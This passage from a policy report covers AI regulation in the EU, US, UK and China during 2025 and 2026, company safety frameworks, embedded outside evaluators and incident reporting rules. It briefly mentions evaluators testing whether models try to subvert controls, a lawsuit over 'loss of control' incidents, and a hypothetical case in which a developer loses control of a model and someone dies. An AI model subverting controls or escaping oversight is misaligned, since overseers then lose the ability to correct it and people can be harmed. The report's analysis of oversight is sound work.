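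In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named Mistral AI among those that had enjoyed free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Unlike a tariff on cars, such measures could directly hurt a European AI company.

The pressure grew in 2026. In April the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that he was discussing the DMA with the Commission, "really for the first time ever". He is quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), in which ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues for a trade investigation. Section 301 of a 1974 US law lets the government investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs or other measures. In June President Trump threatened a 100%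 tariff on EU countries that planned digital services taxes, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports. In July members of Congress asked him for a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026).

President Trump announced an investigation on 24 July, accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies through fines, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). It had apparently not begun by 28 November, when Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged him to start it formally.

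In September the US Justice Department also applied to support Elon Musk's company X in its court challenge to a €120 million fine under the DSA. The department argued that the Commission had tried to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to Lee's *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*. If the EU's General Court accepted a broad version of that argument, American developers could try a similar one against the AI Act, which also applies to companies with no European office.

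A separate trade case, unrelated to digital rules, had gone further by the end of November. USTR (2026) found that the EU and 13 other economies had harmed American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, or 20% if consultations or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory. Public hearings begin on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (Frankl, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected the finding and expects the United States to respect the 15% ceiling agreed in 2025. The 20% rate could still give Washington leverage over digital rules, because the 2025 commitments include the promise on digital trade barriers.

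Given this record, US pressure is a weak explanation for the Digital Omnibus. American complaints were mainly about the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes. If the EU had rewritten the AI Act to satisfy Washington, it would most likely have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models, since most of the leading developers are American. Instead, it kept those duties and gave the AI Office more authority over the same companies' products. US pressure may have made officials more willing to simplify digital law in general, but no public document links that pressure to the delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems.

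The evidence could be different for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is central to Apple's dispute over Siri AI and which the United States and the Commission are now discussing directly. A concession on the DMA could change which AI features reach Europeans without changing the AI Act.

### Britain's missing bill

The British government has postponed the AI legislation that Keir Starmer's government promised. None had appeared by September 2026, two months after Andy Burnham became prime minister, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that in early December the government wanted international agreement to come before a dedicated domestic law.

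Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, it would have four guardrails: people can detect when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A medium-sized market has good reason to seek an international agreement before it regulates. Companies could threaten to leave Britain over rules that it alone imposed, but not over rules that the largest economies shared. But this strategy depends on the United States accepting the kind of rules that its diplomats are meant to resist under the Action Plan.

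Competition only partly explains Britain's delay. Ministers also disagreed about how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. AI was largely peripheral for Burnham when he took office, but a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry and a letter from the AI Security Institute seem to have changed his mind, judging by commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

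The government has also sought powers outside a dedicated AI law. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies are based. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the discretion the clause would give ministers as very broad. If Parliament passes the clause, developers could face binding inspections in Britain before any international agreement exists.

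### China as an argument in Washington

American officials openly say that competition with other countries shapes their AI rules. The Action Plan opens with a race for global dominance in AI, and President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws presents light regulation as a way to win a race with adversaries. Both documents are direct evidence of the administration's reasoning, but they may overstate the role of competition. The administration had other motives for removing rules, and some of its AI policy, such as the ban on "woke" models in federal contracts, has little to do with China.

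Competition with China has also made American policy stricter in some respects. A government worried about a rival wants its own developers to move quickly, but it also wants to control who gets the country's chips and models. The chip export controls and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's model serve that second aim. A developer can therefore face fewer safety duties while facing more limits on its sales.

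Chinese developers advanced quickly under compulsory security assessments, which makes it harder to support the claim that safety rules would give China the lead. But those assessments cover different risks from the EU's, so this doesn't prove that every safety rule has little effect on competitiveness.

### Testing the race to the bottom

The race-to-the-bottom game described earlier predicts that governments will loosen their rules. The main changes of 2025 and 2026 don't follow that pattern consistently.

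| Government | Looser or later rules | Stricter rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Delayed high-risk duties | New bans; enforcement against model providers began |
| US federal government | Revoked the reporting order; tried to displace state laws | Restricted exports of a leading model |
| US states | Colorado replaced its AI Act with a lighter law | California's frontier act took effect; New York and Illinois passed theirs |
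| China | No major relaxation | Rules for AI companions; ethics reviews of research |
| South Korea | Promised no fines for at least a year | AI Basic Act took effect |
| United Kingdom | Put off an AI bill | Sought powers to inspect AI companies |

Colorado and the EU retreated on rules for ordinary business uses of AI, such as hiring. These rules affect banks, shops and employers in every region, and those companies have many political allies. Duties on the most capable models affect only a few developers, and the break-ins of July 2026 made the danger easier to see. In the game's terms, governments may now expect lenient rules to do more harm at home, which favours strict rules.

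Some politicians want to go much further. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes bills in both Britain and the United States that would ban the development of artificial superintelligence. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also halt AI development more broadly until the country had safety rules. The British bill comes from a backbench MP and lacks government support. Such bills rarely become law, so they are better evidence of political concern than of likely regulation.

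A list of new laws can't fully test the theory, because competition may also stop governments from proposing laws. Britain's missing bill could be an example. So could the lack of a federal frontier AI law in the United States, which matters more because most of the leading laboratories are there.

The laboratories' requests for regulation are also hard to interpret. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. A developer that already pays for safety work has a legitimate commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same. It may also prefer one federal law to several state laws, especially if the federal law is weaker. OpenAI's position on whether Illinois could keep its compulsory audits under a national law would be better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

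## Where developers apply one standard in every market

Developers can use the same testing and weight security for a frontier model in every market, so they have little reason to do this work for the EU alone. The leading American developers had published safety frameworks before the EU's Code of Practice or California's SB 53 existed, which is the main evidence against the idea that companies fit their safety work to the weakest law.

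### Company frameworks beside the Code and SB 53

*Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), published by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares the Code with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The versions it uses are dated between April and September 2025. It lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so the pattern may not extend to Chinese developers.

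The table compares the two sets of rules with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing before the Code appeared in July 2025.

| Item | Code of Practice | SB 53 | Earlier practice of the three companies | Can one document serve both? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Send it to the AI Office unredacted | Publish it and follow it | All three had published one | Yes, with a redacted public copy |
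| Capability thresholds | Risk tiers, mostly based on abilities | Thresholds the developer chooses | All three had them | Yes |
| Report on a new model | Full report to the AI Office | Published summary of risk assessments | Public reports on many models | Partly; the Code asks for more |
| Outside evaluators | Generally required | Explain how the company uses them | Used for some models | Yes, if it meets the Code |
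| Security of weights | Protect them against named kinds of attacker | Explain the protection | All three frameworks covered it | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Assess the risk | Not a catastrophic risk under the act | Not among the tracked risks in mid-2025 | Only if the company adds it for the EU |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | Report to California | No routine reports to regulators | No; the definitions and deadlines differ |
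| Risks from internal use | No separate periodic summary | Summary to California, by default every three months | No routine reports to regulators | No |

One document can therefore cover most of what a company has to plan and test, but not what it has to report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has written a template for such a document, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on elements common to company policies, though METR warns that it may not fully meet the Code.

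In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so a company has a legal reason to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, whether or not this was Anthropic's intention.

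### What the dates show

The overlap may exist because EU rules spread, because legislators wrote company practice into law, or because legislators and companies drew on the same international commitments. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations.

- September 2023: Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- October 2023: The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code.
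- December 2023: OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind published its first framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.
- February 2025: Meta and xAI, which had both made the Seoul promise, published their first versions around the agreed deadline.
- July 2025: The Commission published the Code of Practice.
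- September 2025: California's governor signed SB 53.

The Code can't have prompted frameworks that companies wrote up to 22 months before it. The companies knew that some EU law was coming, because the European Parliament had proposed duties for such models in June 2023. But they came up with the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds themselves, and the Code and SB 53 later adopted it. Meta and xAI fit the third explanation better, since they published only as the Seoul deadline arrived.

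Anthropic's own account supports this order. When it decided to sign the Code in July 2025, Anthropic said it had long championed the values of transparency, safety and accountability. A company would probably say this about any rule it had chosen to accept, so the dates are better evidence than the statement.

The EU's influence is more likely to show in what companies added after the Code, and harmful manipulation is the best candidate. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, but in July the Code made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September, about ten weeks later. Because the framework covers Google's models everywhere, the timing suggests that the Code had some effect beyond Europe, though Google may have planned the change earlier.

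Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in 2026 is weaker evidence. The company gave access only to vetted partners. In a law firm's view, published on Mondaq, this matched measures suggested in EU guidance, such as staged access and monitoring for misuse. But Anthropic said it wanted to prevent misuse and give defenders time to prepare, and it could easily have done the same without any EU law.

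### Protections that stay in one region

Whether a protection reaches people elsewhere depends partly on whether the developer publishes the required documents. Anyone can read the training-data summaries that the EU requires and the frameworks that California requires. Nobody outside the AI Office has a right to see the unredacted frameworks and model reports that developers send it, and only California receives the summaries on internal use.

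The EU representative, another regional protection, gives the AI Office somebody to contact but does little about a model that people have already downloaded. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses DeepSeek as its example. Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the weights remained available on sites such as Hugging Face. The ban came before the AI Act's duties for model providers applied, so it doesn't test the representative rule directly, but a representative couldn't have recalled the files either. CEPS wants the EU to place duties on the sites that distribute the weights.

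A single global policy can also leave regions with unequal access. According to CEPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks asking Anthropic for the access to Mythos that large American companies already had.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a stricter common standard. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps:

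1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

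Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this had been EU law since August 2025 and that the essay never mentions Europe. The criticism is fair for risk assessment and incident reporting. But the AI Act doesn't require developers to slow down or to give outsiders a desk and a company laptop, so the first step goes well beyond it.

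Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms and reports experts' concern that the companies choose their own evaluators. OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks.

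| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Agreed topics, such as whether models try to subvert controls |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, with no access to internal Slack messages |
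| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Terms vary; OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the OpenAI pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. None of the four pilots tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, who called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

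Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that the redactions affected its findings, and although readers still have to trust METR's judgment, that is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

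A company can't easily avoid these arrangements by moving a training run, because the evaluators examine its work wherever its customers are. But the arrangements last only as long as the company agrees to them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its pilots to the White House accord, which isn't legally binding either.

A law could make the access permanent. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules a few days before Amodei's essay, but Congress had passed none by early December. California acted first, suing OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, ITPro reports.

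### Who gains from common rules

Large companies can have a selfish reason to support safety rules that small competitors find harder to meet. If a law required six embedded evaluators and hosting them cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.015% for one with $20 billion.

Anthropic's record is consistent with both good faith and self-interest. It supported the frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei has called for compulsory outside tests and an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He answers the objection that such rules burden smaller companies by pointing to the $500 million revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Start-ups dispute whether these thresholds spare them the cost, Lawfare notes. For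 instance, a small company may have to prove its safety to customers who expect the same documents that large companies publish. The objection is stronger against the EU's systemic-risk duties, which have no revenue threshold.

Coordinating on pace may improve safety, but competitors who agree to slow down are also agreeing to limit competition, which antitrust law normally forbids. Constantin reports that Amodei therefore wants the US government to mediate talks between companies or narrowly permit them. The more the government itself sets and checks the limits, the less room companies have to use an agreement to protect their lead.

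### The US–China dialogue

Amodei expected his third step to be the hardest. In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue".

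Before a summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He still described the incident channel as something the two sides aimed to establish. After the summit, he said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this.

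None of this gives developers a common rule to follow. President Trump said at the same gathering that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei combines the plan with tighter limits on chip sales to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

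### Legal tools for narrowing the differences

Governments could reduce the differences between their rules without passing identical laws, for example through mutual recognition, under which each government accepts audits done under the other's rules. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for products such as telecoms equipment. For frontier models, there would be few audits to recognize yet, because Illinois is the only one of the three US states to require an annual audit, and its requirement starts in 2028.

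Governments could also adopt shared technical standards, so that one test result is accepted in several markets. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work but doesn't set tests for dangerous abilities. The EU's standards for high-risk systems are late, and the Code of Practice serves a similar function for general-purpose models.

Common incident reporting is the closest to being legally workable. SB 53 already allows California to accept reports made under a federal standard that is at least as strict, but the federal government has not made reporting mandatory.

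Suppose that Halden AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, loses control of a large model and someone dies. From January 2027 it will have 72 hours to report the incident in New York and Illinois, ten days under the EU's Code and 15 days in California. Halden can meet all four deadlines by sending a full report everywhere within 72 hours. But if someone steals the model's weights and nobody is hurt, Halden must report the theft under the Code but not under California's SB 53. The authorities would need a shared definition of an incident as well as a shared deadline to close that gap, because a company has little reason to report a theft voluntarily.
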